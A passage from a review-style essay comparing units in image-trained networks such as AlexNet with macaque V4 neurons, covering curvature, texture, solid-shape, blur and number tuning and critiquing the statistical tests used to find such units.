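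For Conv2-113, the most effective patches contained lines at one orientation, and the most suppressive ones contained texture running roughly at right angles to those lines. The unit's responses to photographs had nothing to do with the corners of objects. It responded to white shapes with a sharp point at the upper left because such shapes tend to have long edges running up to the point, and those edges supplied the line, whereas a broad curve or a concavity there did not. When the shapes moved, different ones presumably put an edge in the right place.

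A physiologist who recorded a neuron like this using only centred shapes could reasonably call it tuned to sharp convex curvature. Its responses to shifted shapes would cast doubt on that description, and its responses to photographs would suggest a simpler one. Other units in the same layer were similar. One responded as strongly to a bedspread and the cushion of a rocking chair as to the boundaries of objects.

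Units in the third to fifth layers were more often what the curvature model had suggested. This table gives examples, with the values from Pospisil and colleagues' own list of units:

| Unit | Fit to curvature model (r) | Translation invariance (TI) | Most effective photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Lines at one orientation |
| Conv3-156 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws |
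| Conv4-203 | 0.71 | 0.77 | Wheels |
| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Pointed tops, such as wolves' ears and steeples |
| Conv5-161 | 0.72 | 0.85 | Rounded tops of white dogs' heads |
| FC7-3591 | 0.78 | 0.89 | Starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears |

The curvature model fits Conv2-113 better than any of the four middle-layer units, but unlike them, Conv2-113 doesn't follow object boundaries. The fit alone is therefore a poor way to find units that do.

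Conv5-144 is the clearest success. Its fitted preference is for a curvature of 0.9 at 89 degrees, which is a sharp point facing straight up, and it responds to wolves' ears and steeples. Conv3-156 is less clear because its fitted curve for position is 171 degrees wide. The model therefore predicts that the preferred curvature on the opposite side of a shape would still produce 57% of the maximum response. The unit's preference for lower edges is obvious in the photographs but barely appears in the fit.

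Units in the last three layers seem to respond to more than shape, and probably also need the right colour, texture or background. For the most V4-like units, the best photograph drew about twice the response of the best white shape in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times in the final layer. Pospisil and colleagues therefore recommend the middle-layer units as models of V4, even though FC7-3591 has the highest scores.

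That recommendation depends on human judgement. Pospisil and colleagues examined the ten highest-scoring units in each of seven layers and decided by eye which ones followed boundaries. They did not measure how strongly a unit distinguishes a boundary from a similar line within a texture, so they found promising units but did not establish what proportion of curvature-tuned units track the edges of objects.

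If a unit that detects oriented lines can produce a good curvature fit, some V4 neurons with good fits might also respond to something other than curvature. Pasupathy and Connor's checks at several positions make line detection, as in Conv2-113, an unlikely explanation for most of their sample, but they don't exclude every alternative. Pospisil and colleagues raise the possibility that neurons that appear tuned to curvature are selective for the texture or colour of a few objects that matter to the monkey.

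### Predicting neurons with a single unit

Matching both units and neurons to the curvature model compares them only indirectly. Pospisil and colleagues also tested whether a single unit could predict a neuron's responses directly. For each of the 109 neurons, they used four-fifths of the shapes to pick the best curvature model and the best of AlexNet's 22,096 distinct units, then tested both on the remaining fifth. They repeated this 50 times with different random splits.

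The curvature model and the AlexNet units performed about equally well. The curvature model predicted 56 neurons better and a unit predicted 53 better. Only 21 of these differences were statistically significant, 11 in favour of the curvature model and 10 in favour of a unit.

The curvature model and the best-matching AlexNet units mostly explained the same part of the neurons' behaviour. After Pospisil and colleagues removed what the curvature model could explain, the median correlation between a neuron and its best unit was 0.29. The curvature model's median correlation with the full responses was 0.47, or about 22% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance is noise, but a typical neuron evidently does a good deal that neither a curvature model nor any single unit captures.

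Testing on new shapes rules out some chance matches, but searching through so many units still gives the network an advantage. An untrained network would have been a useful third model to compare, but Pospisil and colleagues report the comparison only for the trained one.

The comparison also used shapes centred in the neuron's receptive field, so a unit could be the best match without any translation invariance. *Evaluating and Interpreting a Convolutional Neural Net as a Model of V4* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2017), an earlier account of the project, mentions that even units in the second layer, which includes Conv2-113, could serve as good models of V4 neurons in this sense.

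Later work with the same 109 neurons suggests that the curvature model was too simple a standard. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, built a model with stages for V1, V2 and V4 and fitted 72 weights in its last stage to each neuron. Weights could be positive or negative, so part of an outline could raise or lower the predicted response. On shapes left out of the fitting, the median correlation was 0.60, and it fell to 0.52 when only positive weights were allowed. They conclude that V4 neurons combine several parts of an outline, some exciting and some inhibiting, while a single Gaussian describes only the most exciting part.

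Mehrani and Tsotsos describe AlexNet's units as a poor fit to the V4 data because the units' correlations were lower than those of most of the models they compared. That judgement is a little harsh. Their own model had 72 weights to adjust for each neuron, while nobody had adjusted the AlexNet units to the neurons, and the units still did about as well as the single-Gaussian model. But the low correlations do make the original match less important. The APC model is a deliberately simplified description of V4 neurons, so a unit that fits it resembles that description and not necessarily the neurons themselves.

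### Was the match to be expected?

The journal *eLife* published its decision letter on the paper along with the reply. The letter includes an objection that applies to many comparisons of networks with brains. The reviewing editor, Eilon Vaadia, summarized the two anonymous reviewers' nearly opposite opinions of what the study added.

On the critical view, the study "has to work out the way that it did". Natural images shaped both the monkey's visual system, through evolution and experience, and the network, through training, so it is no surprise that neurons and units respond to similar features. Physiologists already knew that V2 and V4 neurons respond to the borders of objects, and engineers had designed convolutional networks to tolerate shifts in position. According to the letter, more important questions remained open, such as how the tuning is distributed among neurons and among units,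 and which biological mechanisms produce it.

Pospisil and colleagues replied that nobody could have predicted the result, because the two systems differ in so many ways:

- The monkeys grew up in an animal colony. They had never seen a forest or the ocean, and had probably never seen an example of most of AlexNet's thousand categories.
- A monkey has to move and grasp things in a three-dimensional world. AlexNet only had to label still photographs, and its training included no information about where the boundaries of objects were.
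- The two are built differently: AlexNet has no retina, for example, and no feedback from later areas.

They added that if the search had failed, critics could have called that unsurprising too, citing the same differences. They also pointed out that physiologists disagree about what V4 neurons do, so it was odd to treat the answer as known.

The reply is convincing on translation invariance. The editors took it to be part of the design, but the untrained network shows that AlexNet's design mostly doesn't produce it. On the other questions, each side makes a point that supports the other, perhaps more than it intended.

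If the editors are right that natural images lead any capable visual system to develop curvature tuning, the match is less striking, but this shared influence would justify reasoning from units to neurons. A curvature unit would be a sign that the images promote curvature tuning, and neurons under the same influence should then tend to have it. The paper's long list of differences makes the match more impressive, but it also gives less reason to expect that the next interesting unit in AlexNet will have a counterpart in V4.

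The remark about a failed search also affects how much a successful search can show. If networks differ from brains in ways that made the search equally likely to fail whether or not V4 neurons had the tuning, then it was also equally likely to succeed in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and finding the unit is no evidence about V4.

This bears on the reply's boldest claim, that a network match can help validate recordings. Pospisil and colleagues write that a selectivity reported by electrophysiologists "might seem questionable, but can gain more traction" once it appears in a network trained on natural images. How much a match helps depends on what people doubt. It adds little support for the claim that the 109 neurons responded to the shapes as reported, which few people would doubt anyway.

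The serious dispute is over whether V4 neurons really detect object boundaries. Some neuroscientists suspect that they respond to general statistics of the image, including texture, and that their apparent selectivity for boundaries is a by-product. A good fit to the curvature model can't settle this, because Conv2-113 fits well and responds to lines and texture. The middle-layer units are more helpful, since they show that training a network only to name objects can produce real boundary detectors. That makes the boundary interpretation of V4 somewhat more plausible. It also suggests why neurons might have such tuning, and gives physiologists a model on which to test stimuli that would distinguish the two interpretations. Pospisil and colleagues say they had already begun using the units to choose stimuli for their own V4 recordings.

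More measurements of living neurons have strengthened the evidence for curvature selectivity. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) used two kinds of imaging and found patches of V4, less than a millimetre across, in which neurons responded more to curved contours than to straight ones. Neighbouring neurons within a patch still differed considerably in the shapes they preferred. Another imaging study, *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey*, describes such patches too. *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4* reports neurons' preferences for the curvature, closure, symmetry and orientation of contours taken from natural images, which partly addresses the concern that white cut-out shapes are too artificial.

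### Other V4 properties to look for in the units

A unit that shares two properties with V4 neurons may still lack others. Pospisil and colleagues list four more properties that curvature-tuned V4 neurons are known to have. The neurons keep their shape preferences across a range of colours and, to some degree, when a shape changes size. They also respond less to accidental contours, such as the edge created where one object covers another, and tolerate partial covering of some parts of a shape.

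The most direct follow-up tested blur rather than curvature. Earlier recordings had found V4 neurons that respond best to shapes with slightly blurred edges. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, showed the same AlexNet the same 362 shapes at seven levels of blur (2,534 images) and found units that responded most at intermediate levels. They put the proportion at roughly 20%, as in V4. The agreement is loose, because the proportion depends heavily on how blur selectivity is defined. In the second layer, 11% of units passed a lenient test and only 2.7% passed a strict one.

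Photographs also revealed that some units responded to a border between a sharp region and a blurred one, like the outline of a bird in focus against a hazy background. Entezari and Bair judged by eye that 36 of the 256 units in the second layer were mainly of this type. Tests with blurred shapes had missed many of them. The two researchers predict that visual cortex contains similar neurons, which physiologists have yet to characterise well, and recommend looking for them with stimuli whose borders are defined by blur.

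Evidence on the four listed properties is more indirect:

- **Size.** *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) had already compared AlexNet and another network, VGG-16, with neurons in IT. The networks' tolerance of changes in position was similar to that of the neurons, but their tolerance of changes in size was not. This is a warning for V4, although IT is a later area.
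- **Colour.** *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* used 50 objects in 12 colours. Early in AlexNet, the pattern of similarities among the colours was much the same for different objects, but by the end it varied substantially from object to object. The analysis covers whole layers, so it doesn't show whether single curvature units keep their preferences when the colour changes.
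- **Accidental contours.** *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* found units that respond differently to the same border depending on which side the object is on, a signal that could help to tell an object's own edge from an accidental one. They were in PredNet, a network for predicting video, and not in one trained to name objects.

None of these studies tested AlexNet's boundary units the way physiologists tested the V4 neurons, and there seems to be no close equivalent for partial covering. A direct test would take little work because the units are public and the stimuli already exist.

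Recent comparisons increasingly use groups of neurons and newer networks. Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw (2026), in *Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4*, recorded from a 96-electrode array in one young macaque. A simple classifier using the combined activity identified natural silhouettes twice as accurately as synthetic ones that lacked natural features. Some middle layers of AlexNet and VGG showed a modest advantage for natural shapes, and the newer ConvNeXt showed a much larger one.

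Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025), in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, returned to AlexNet to study how shape tuning might arise. They traced how units in the third layer combine signals from the first two layers. From this they predicted that V4 neurons tuned to three-dimensional shape should depend almost entirely on coarse patterns of light and dark, while those tuned to flat shape should depend more on colour contrast. They have begun testing this prediction by comparing the two groups of neurons in monkeys.

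## Texture and solid shape: which features V4 neurons and network units prefer

The curvature model fits the responses of AlexNet unit Conv2-113 well, but the unit responds to lines and texture, not object boundaries. The same could be true of some V4 neurons that seem to be tuned to curvature.

In *Representation of Naturalistic Image Structure in the Primate Visual Cortex*, Movshon and Simoncelli explore the minority view that the visual system is devoted more to the "stuff" between edges, such as bark, pebbles or leaves, than to the edges themselves. For half a century, most vision researchers assumed that the brain detects edges and assembles them into corners, contours and finally objects. Movshon and Simoncelli are suspicious of this idea. They think it appeals to people because it is how we would draw a scene, which is a poor guide to how the brain analyses one. Edges take up very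 little of most natural scenes, and even a realistic drawing needs shading and texture.

Ziemba and Freeman argued in 2015 that neurons tuned to the statistics of textures could show a preference for certain shapes as a by-product, according to Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019) in *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4*.

### Texture statistics

A texture is a part of an image filled with similar elements whose positions, sizes and colours vary somewhat at random. Movshon and Simoncelli quote the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin: "A man has form; a crowd has man-texture." Two photographs of the same gravel path look alike even if they don't match pixel by pixel. Texture statistics are averages over an image that capture what such photographs have in common.

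Bela Julesz, who pioneered this approach, first tried averages calculated from pairs of pixels. He gave up after he and his colleagues constructed textures that agreed in those averages and still looked obviously different. A later method, by Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli, replaces pixels with the responses of model V1 neurons and uses the results to synthesize new textures:

1. A program passes a photograph of a texture through a model of V1, with filters for several orientations and sizes at every position.
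2. It takes two filters that are close in position, orientation or size, multiplies their responses, and averages the product over the whole image. It repeats this for many pairs.
3. It measures the same averages in an image of random noise.
4. It adjusts the pixels of the noise, step by step, to bring these averages closer to the photograph's.

*Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos* lists simpler properties that the method also matches, such as the mean and variance of the brightness. The finished image looks like the texture in the photograph, and starting from different noise gives a different sample of the same texture.

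Experimenters compare these images with control noise that has the same amount of each orientation and each size of detail, but no other structure. For example, suppose a vertical filter and a horizontal filter both respond 1, 0, 1, 0 at the same four places in an image. Each filter averages 0.5, and so does their product. If the horizontal filter responded 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, it would still average 0.5, but the product would average zero. The noise preserves each filter's average but not the average of their product, so a neuron that responds more to the texture than to the noise must be sensitive to some structure that only the texture has.

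Movshon, Simoncelli and their colleagues showed macaques images of texture and noise while recording from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2. The V1 neurons responded almost equally to both, while the V2 neurons as a group responded clearly more to texture. Brain scans of three people gave the same result. When the researchers alternated natural photographs with textures synthesized from them, areas up to V3 responded little to the change, but V4 and later areas responded strongly. So by V4, the statistics that the photographs and textures share no longer fully explain the response.

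*Gradual Development of Visual Texture-Selective Properties Between Macaque Areas V2 and V4* reports that V4 neurons were slightly more sensitive than V2 neurons to the statistics that distinguish textures from noise. Lee and colleagues could pick out texture regardless of contrast from V4 responses, much less accurately from V2 responses, and not at all from V1 responses.

It is harder to establish whether the animal uses these signals. In *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) trained two monkeys to judge whether an image looked more like natural texture or noise, and recorded from V1 and V2 during the task. Single neurons in both areas carried much less information than the monkeys' judgements, though V2 neurons came closer, especially those that preferred texture.

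Movshon and Simoncelli also warn against inferring too much from averages. A population of V2 neurons can represent texture statistics, but this does not establish what any one of those neurons responds to.

### Shape and texture tuning in the same V4 neurons

Kim and colleagues tested both descriptions on the same cells. They recorded from 101 V4 neurons in two macaques and tested each neuron with 225 shapes and 168 texture patches. The shapes were 30 of the outlines that Pasupathy and Connor had used, most of them at eight rotations. The patches came from 21 textures, chosen to be coarse or fine, regular or irregular, and with or without a dominant direction. Shapes and textures had the same average brightness. The researchers used a variety of patterns to locate each receptive field, to avoid biasing the sample toward neurons that prefer shapes.

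The neurons' preferences ranged along a continuum from shapes to textures, with most between the extremes. One neuron fired at up to 32 spikes a second for shapes but never above a fifth of that rate for textures. Another preferred textures without parallel lines, regardless of the lines' orientation. After correction for the larger number of shapes, 52 neurons responded significantly more strongly to their best shape than to their best texture, and 19 showed the opposite preference.

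The curvature model fitted 42 of the neurons well, with a correlation above 0.6. A model based on coarseness, direction, regularity and contrast met the same threshold for 27 neurons. Only six neurons met it for both models, but about 11 would have done so if the two kinds of tuning were unrelated, so there is some specialisation, though the neurons do not divide cleanly into two types. Neither model fitted the remaining 38 neurons well.

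To test whether shape preferences depended on texture, Kim and colleagues filled three outlines with ten textures and recorded the responses of 43 neurons. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes to its preferred outline and 10 to another, and a change of texture halves its response to the first. If shape and texture preferences are independent and multiply, the same change should reduce the response to the second outline from 10 spikes to 5. Such predictions had an average correlation of 0.90 with the real responses, so they accounted for about 81% of the variance.

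This is evidence against Ziemba and Freeman's proposal. Changing the texture changes the image statistics a great deal, so a shape preference that depended on those statistics should have changed too, and it mostly didn't. The test could have been harder, though. None of the ten textures had a dominant direction, so none added many lines at one orientation. The shapes also stood on plain grey, which gave each a visible outer edge whatever the texture inside it. If the shapes had directional textures and a patterned background, a neuron tuned to image statistics would be less likely to be mistaken for a boundary detector.

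Kim and colleagues also fitted a model that combines oriented filters to each neuron's responses to shapes. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.61 with responses to new shapes, but only 0.02 with responses to textures. Fitting the model to shapes and textures together raised the correlation for new textures to only 0.10. A simple combination of orientations therefore doesn't explain both kinds of tuning, although the researchers did not try a wider range of V1 filters.

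Neurons began to distinguish among shapes about 55 milliseconds after an image appeared, and among textures after about 85 milliseconds. The delay was shorter, but still present, in the 15 neurons whose responses varied most with texture. This order is hard to explain if shape preferences are a by-product of texture tuning.

The delay may occur because texture tuning depends on connections between neighbouring neurons in the same area, which are slower than connections from one area to the next. AlexNet has no connections between units in the same layer, so any texture sensitivity in its units must arise another way.

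Pasupathy, Kim and Popovkina (2019) reviewed the wider evidence in *Object shape and surface properties are jointly encoded* and concluded that neurons encode both kinds of feature together. That conclusion leaves out the features that suppress a neuron. In Karantzas and colleagues' models of V4 neurons, the most exciting images often contained curved contours or textured surfaces, and the most suppressive images contained different contours or contrasting textures.

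### Texture-sensitive units in AlexNet

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, asked whether the first two layers of AlexNet differ in the same way as V1 and V2. They used the images from the monkey experiments, 225 textures and 225 noise controls, made from 15 original textures. They shrank the images and spaced the first layer's filters more closely so that the receptive fields of second-layer units covered about as much of each image as those of V2 neurons had.

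Their measure was the modulation index, which the physiologists had also used:

M = (response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

The average index was about 0 in V1 and 0.12 in V2, compared with −0.04 in AlexNet's first layer and 0.18 in its second. A neuron with an index of 0.12 fires about 27% more to texture than to noise, and a unit with an index of 0.18 responds about 44% more. The average therefore rose from AlexNet's first layer to its second, as it did from V1 to V2, but by a larger amount. However, the textures that most affected the units differed from those that most affected the neurons.

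Laskar and colleagues then looked for a subset of units that matched V2 better. From 512 second-layer units, they first picked the one whose indices for the 15 textures came closest to the average of the V2 neurons. They then repeatedly added the unit that brought the subset's average closest to that of V2, until they had 103 units, the same number as the V2 neurons. The distance from the V2 data was 0.37 for randomly chosen units and 0.03 for the selected ones. It was 0.22 when they selected units on some images and tested them on others.

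A search like this can find a match that means little. The 103 units only had to match V2 on average, so none of them had to resemble a V2 neuron. For example, two units with indices of 0.40 and −0.16 have an average index of 0.12, even though the second prefers noise. The test images were new samples of the same 15 textures, so the test also doesn't show that the chosen units would match V2 on other textures.

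The controls are more convincing than the match. The same procedure could not find a good subset in the first layer, where the distance on new images was 0.63, and enlarging the pool of first-layer units didn't solve the problem. With random weights in both layers, the distance for the second layer was 0.52. The procedure therefore works only if the pool contains suitable units, and training on photographs produces them.

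Training matters most in the first layer. When Laskar and colleagues kept the trained first layer and gave the second layer random weights, the match was worse than in the fully trained network but still fairly good. They suggest that the first layer's filters have to suit the orientations and sizes of detail common in natural images before the next layer can pick out texture. Physiologists already knew from recordings that V2 is sensitive to texture. This experiment, which nobody could do on a monkey, gives them an idea about how V2 might acquire that sensitivity.

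AlexNet's deeper layers matched the V2 data at least as well as its second layer did, and the fourth came closest, at 0.09, so the comparison doesn't establish that the second layer corresponds to V2 in particular. The second layer also needed more than 103 units to separate the 15 textures as well as 103 V2 neurons did.

### Whether networks recognise objects by texture

One reason to draw conclusions about neurons from network units is that networks and primates both have to recognise objects. This reason is weaker if they use different information to do so.

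People rely mainly on shape to recognize objects. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues tested whether two image-trained networks do too. They first filled silhouettes of 40 objects with the surface texture of other objects. The network VGG-19 chose the object with the matching shape five times, the one with the matching texture four times, and neither in most cases, so this experiment alone is little evidence of a preference for texture.

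In a later experiment, Baker and colleagues separated the overall shape of an object from the small pieces of its outline. When they disrupted the overall shape but kept the local pieces, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the local outline but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks use some local relations between edges but have no access to the shape of a whole object.

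In the same year, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify images by local texture, whereas people rely on shape. According to Kim and colleagues, Geirhos's group could also make a network prefer shape by training it on suitable images. The bias therefore depends on the training images and is not built into convolutional networks.

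Lieber and colleagues (2025), in *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images*, still describe convolutional models of vision as emphasising texture over shape, unlike primates. This is a general description, not a new measurement, and networks probably differ in how much they favour texture. Wube and colleagues found an advantage for natural silhouettes in ConvNeXt, but their tests contained no competing textures, so the result doesn't show whether that network would follow shape or texture in a photograph.

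A network's bias towards texture makes its shape-tuned units weaker evidence about V4 neurons in two ways. Training may have produced such a unit in AlexNet because curved edges help the network recognise textures such as fur, feathers or basketwork. If so, the unit is poor evidence that recognising objects by their outlines produces curvature tuning. Even if the unit responds to the outlines of objects, later layers may give its signal little weight, which makes it even poorer evidence that V4 neurons encode curvature.

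Baker and colleagues found that the networks could use local pieces of an outline, and V4 neurons also respond to such pieces, so the objection is weaker than it seems. A network could resemble V4 and still fail to put the pieces together as people do.

*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a similar result from monkey IT, at the end of the pathway, using objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. The neurons were tuned to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode from their responses. The researchers then used the responses to perform a matching task, in which one picture shared the sample's shape and another shared its texture. The responses consistently grouped pictures by texture, about as strongly as the networks did. If this holds up, the difference between people and networks arises at least partly after IT, and a network that classifies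 by texture could still be a fair model of neurons up to and including IT.

Lieber and colleagues looked for shape information in V4 using series of images that changed gradually from objects to textures. They adapted the Portilla–Simoncelli method to match the statistics separately within small regions of a photograph. With tiny regions, the image stayed close to the photograph. As the regions grew, the texture stayed the same but the arrangement of its parts became more scrambled, until the objects were lost.

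On average, V4 neurons responded just as strongly to fully scrambled images as to photographs. But when Lieber and colleagues trained classifiers on the responses of groups of neurons, the classifiers were 50% better at telling two photographs apart than at telling two scrambled images apart. The groups carried information about shape that didn't appear in the average firing rate. Earlier recordings cited by Movshon and Simoncelli found stronger responses to photographs in V4, so the result for average rates may depend on the images.

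The shape information was also easily lost. The classifiers could tell photographs from scrambled images but had trouble telling lightly scrambled images from fully scrambled ones, as if light scrambling had already removed most of what V4 registers. An image similarity measure based on a convolutional network showed the same pattern, while standard measures did not. That network had been trained to predict how people judge damage to an image, so the agreement is not evidence about networks trained only to classify objects.

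### Solid shape

Pasupathy and Connor's white shapes were flat, and so were the shapes that Pospisil and colleagues showed to AlexNet. A neuron that seems tuned to a flat outline may respond more strongly to a solid object with the same outline. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, found V4 neurons selective for three-dimensional shapes drawn with shading, although the direction of the light also affected the responses.

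Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021), in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, used each neuron's responses to choose stimuli. They began with 80 random solid shapes made of branching, rounded parts. Over several generations, a program then produced variations, mostly on the shapes that had drawn the strongest responses. The researchers also showed some of the effective shapes in four versions with the same outline: solid with a matte surface, solid with a polished surface, flat and bright, and flat and dark.

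To compare the versions, they used a solid-preference index:

SP = (S − F) / max(S, F)

Here S is the neuron's total response to the solid shapes, with whichever surface drew the stronger response, and F is its total response to the flat shapes, at whichever brightness drew the stronger response. The index is 1 for a neuron that responds only to solid shapes, −1 for one that responds only to flat shapes, and 0 for one that responds equally to both. One neuron that responded most strongly to a narrow shaft with a bulbous end at the lower left scored 0.57, so solid versions drew a little over twice the response of flat ones.

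Of the 143 neurons, 94 scored above zero. In the paper's summary, Srinath and colleagues give the more cautious estimate that roughly half of V4 neurons are more tuned and responsive to solid shape. Many of the others clearly preferred flat shapes. The researchers also used a microscope that images the activity of many neurons at once, and found that neurons preferring solid shapes and neurons preferring flat ones occupy separate patches of V4.

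The search might have favoured solid shapes, because the program varied only those and made the flat versions from them. Srinath and colleagues reply that most neurons ranked the shapes similarly in both forms, so a search for effective solid shapes usually found effective flat ones too. They also got nearly the same distribution of preferences in the microscope experiments, which used a fixed set of matched shapes.

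A solid shape also differs from its flat version in surface shading, so a neuron that seems to prefer the solid shape could be responding to gradual changes in brightness. This is another version of the boundary-versus-surface dispute. Srinath and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that the tuning persisted across several depth cues, including shading, highlights, reflection and the slight difference between the two eyes' views. A neuron that responded only to one pattern of brightness would be unlikely to keep its preference across all of them.

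Besides recording from neurons, Srinath and colleagues analysed AlexNet and found a similar distribution of sensitivity to flat and solid shape in its third layer. This result adds little to the recordings as evidence about V4, but it helps explain the preference. AlexNet learned only to label single photographs. If its units distinguish solid from flat shapes, that learning is enough to produce the distinction, and monkeys may not need touch or binocular vision to develop it.

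Srinath and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that processing solid shape early is a computational advantage that arose through both evolution and network training. Testing this would require checking whether a network recognises objects less well without early units that process solid shape.

### Blur

For blur, too, the recordings came first and rival descriptions came later, from the network. Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018), in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4*, found V4 neurons tuned to both the shape of an object and the blur of its edge. Differences in the size, brightness or curvature of the stimuli did not explain the blur tuning. The researchers could describe it as a separate process that raises or lowers a shape-selective neuron's response.

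Seven units in AlexNet's second layer passed the strict test for blur selectivity that Entezari and Bair used, but they preferred different features in photographs. Five responded most to out-of-focus regions. One often preferred gradual shading, such as the light on a vacuum cleaner's rounded surface, and one responded to a border between a blurred region and a sharply textured one.

All seven had received the same label when tested with simple shapes. Neurons that respond best to blurred shapes could differ in the same way. To find out, researchers would need to test Oleskiw and colleagues' V4 neurons with shaded surfaces and out-of-focus backgrounds.

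## Number and face units, some of them in untrained networks

Researchers have trained networks to name objects and found units in them that respond most to a particular number of items. The number of items seems much less useful for naming objects than curvature, texture or blur, since a photograph of cranes gets the label "crane" whether it contains one bird or five. Researchers have also found number units, and units that prefer faces, in networks whose weights are still random.

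### Number units after training on photographs

People and many other animals can judge roughly how many items are in view without counting. Physiologists have found neurons that may underlie this ability. One neuron might fire most to four dots, and less the further the number is from four. Such neurons exist even in monkeys never trained to judge number.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for the same tuning in a network with eight convolutional layers. The network had learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories and classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. The researchers tested it on displays of 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 items, and recorded the responses of all 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer.

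A display with more dots usually also has more total dot area, more crowding or a wider spread, and a unit might respond to any of these. Nasr and colleagues therefore made three sets of displays:

- In the standard set, all the dots had about the same radius.
- In the first control set, the total area of the dots and the average distance between them stayed constant.
- In the second control set, the items had various shapes. In displays of more than four items, their convex hull (the outline of a rubber band stretched around all of them) was always a pentagon of the same circumference.

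If a unit responds to total area, its response would vary with number in the standard set but not in the first control set. A unit that responds to number should respond the same way in all three sets.

There were 336 images, seven for each combination of number and set. For each unit, the researchers ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation due to number, the variation due to set, and the remaining variation among images with the same number and set. They called a unit number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither the set nor the interaction did. An interaction would mean that the effect of number differed between sets.

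The test was passed by 3,601 units, or 9.6%. If responses had been unrelated to both number and set, about 1% of units, or 370, would have passed by chance, so chance does not explain most of the 3,601.

The units resembled number neurons in several ways. About 10% of neurons recorded in untrained monkeys are number-selective too. Most units preferred small numbers, with 78% preferring 1, 2, 4 or 6. Tuning was broader for larger numbers but had a nearly constant width on a logarithmic scale. Relative to its peak response, a unit that prefers 20 therefore responds to 24 about as strongly as a unit that prefers 5 responds to 6.

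Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to use the responses of the number-selective units to classify whether two displays had the same number of items. It was correct 81% of the time. When it was wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number had dropped to 91% of its usual level. The activity of monkey neurons drops similarly when the animal makes a mistake.

These similarities need some qualification because the neuronal tuning curves came from prefrontal cortex, well outside the visual pathway that the network was meant to model, in monkeys performing a number-matching task. The researchers also grouped units by preferred number before averaging their curves, which would produce a peak at the preferred number even from random responses, but not the gradual decline on either side.

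Nasr and colleagues concluded that the number sense rests on "mechanisms inherent to the visual system" and could be a by-product of seeing natural images.

### What the selection test measures

Zhang and Wu (2020) published the main criticism in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that 336 images were far too few for testing 37,632 units, and repeated the test with more images. Only about 2% of units passed with 20 images per combination of number and set, and none passed with 80.

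They attribute the original result to the small sample, but chance alone can't explain the pattern. The share of units that pass by accident would stay near 1% however many units or images the researchers used, so a fall to zero must have another cause. The likely cause is that a unit passes only if the stimulus set has no significant effect on it. A small effect of dot size or spacing goes undetected with few images but becomes significant with many, and the unit then fails.

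For example, suppose a unit's average response is 10 in one set and 9.5 in another, with a standard deviation of 2 among images. At seven images per combination, each set has 112 images, and the difference of 0.5 is 1.9 times its standard error, which is not significant at the 0.01 level. At 80 images per combination, the same difference is 6.3 times its standard error, which is significant, so the unit fails even though its tuning to number has not changed.

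Zhang and Wu showed that no unit in the network responds to number alone. This is a serious problem for the claim that these units represent number in the abstract. But physiologists apply the same test to neurons with similarly small samples, and many number neurons might also fail if a monkey could view thousands of displays.

Zhang and Wu trained another network specifically to report the number of items, and about 60% of its units passed even with 100 images per combination. The units passed only when the test displays resembled the training displays. When the dots varied 50% more in size, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%, and none of its units passed with 100 images per combination.

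Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, suspected that the object-trained network had failed because it learned from photographs and was then tested on dots. They trained and tested new networks on computer-generated pictures of everyday objects such as bottles and donuts. Even so, very few units passed:

| Study | What the network had learned | Test images | Units that passed |
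|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Naming objects | 336 dot displays | 9.6% |
| Zhang and Wu | Naming objects | 960 dot displays | About 2% |
| Zhang and Wu | Naming objects | 3,840 dot displays | 0% |
| Zhang and Wu | Reporting number | 4,800 dot displays | About 60% |
| Brandes and colleagues | Naming objects | 16,000 pictures of objects | 0.39% |
| Brandes and colleagues | Reporting number | 16,000 pictures of objects | 0.05% |

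The network in the last row could report number quite well, scoring 0.64 on familiar kinds of picture, where 1 is perfect and guessing among the 16 possible numbers would give about 0.06. Yet it had fewer number-selective units than the object-trained network, and fewer than chance would produce if its responses were unrelated to number and picture type. Brandes and colleagues conclude that the network represents number in patterns across many units. The test can therefore miss information about number that a network uses, and it can also pick out units that respond partly to something else.

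### Number tuning with random weights

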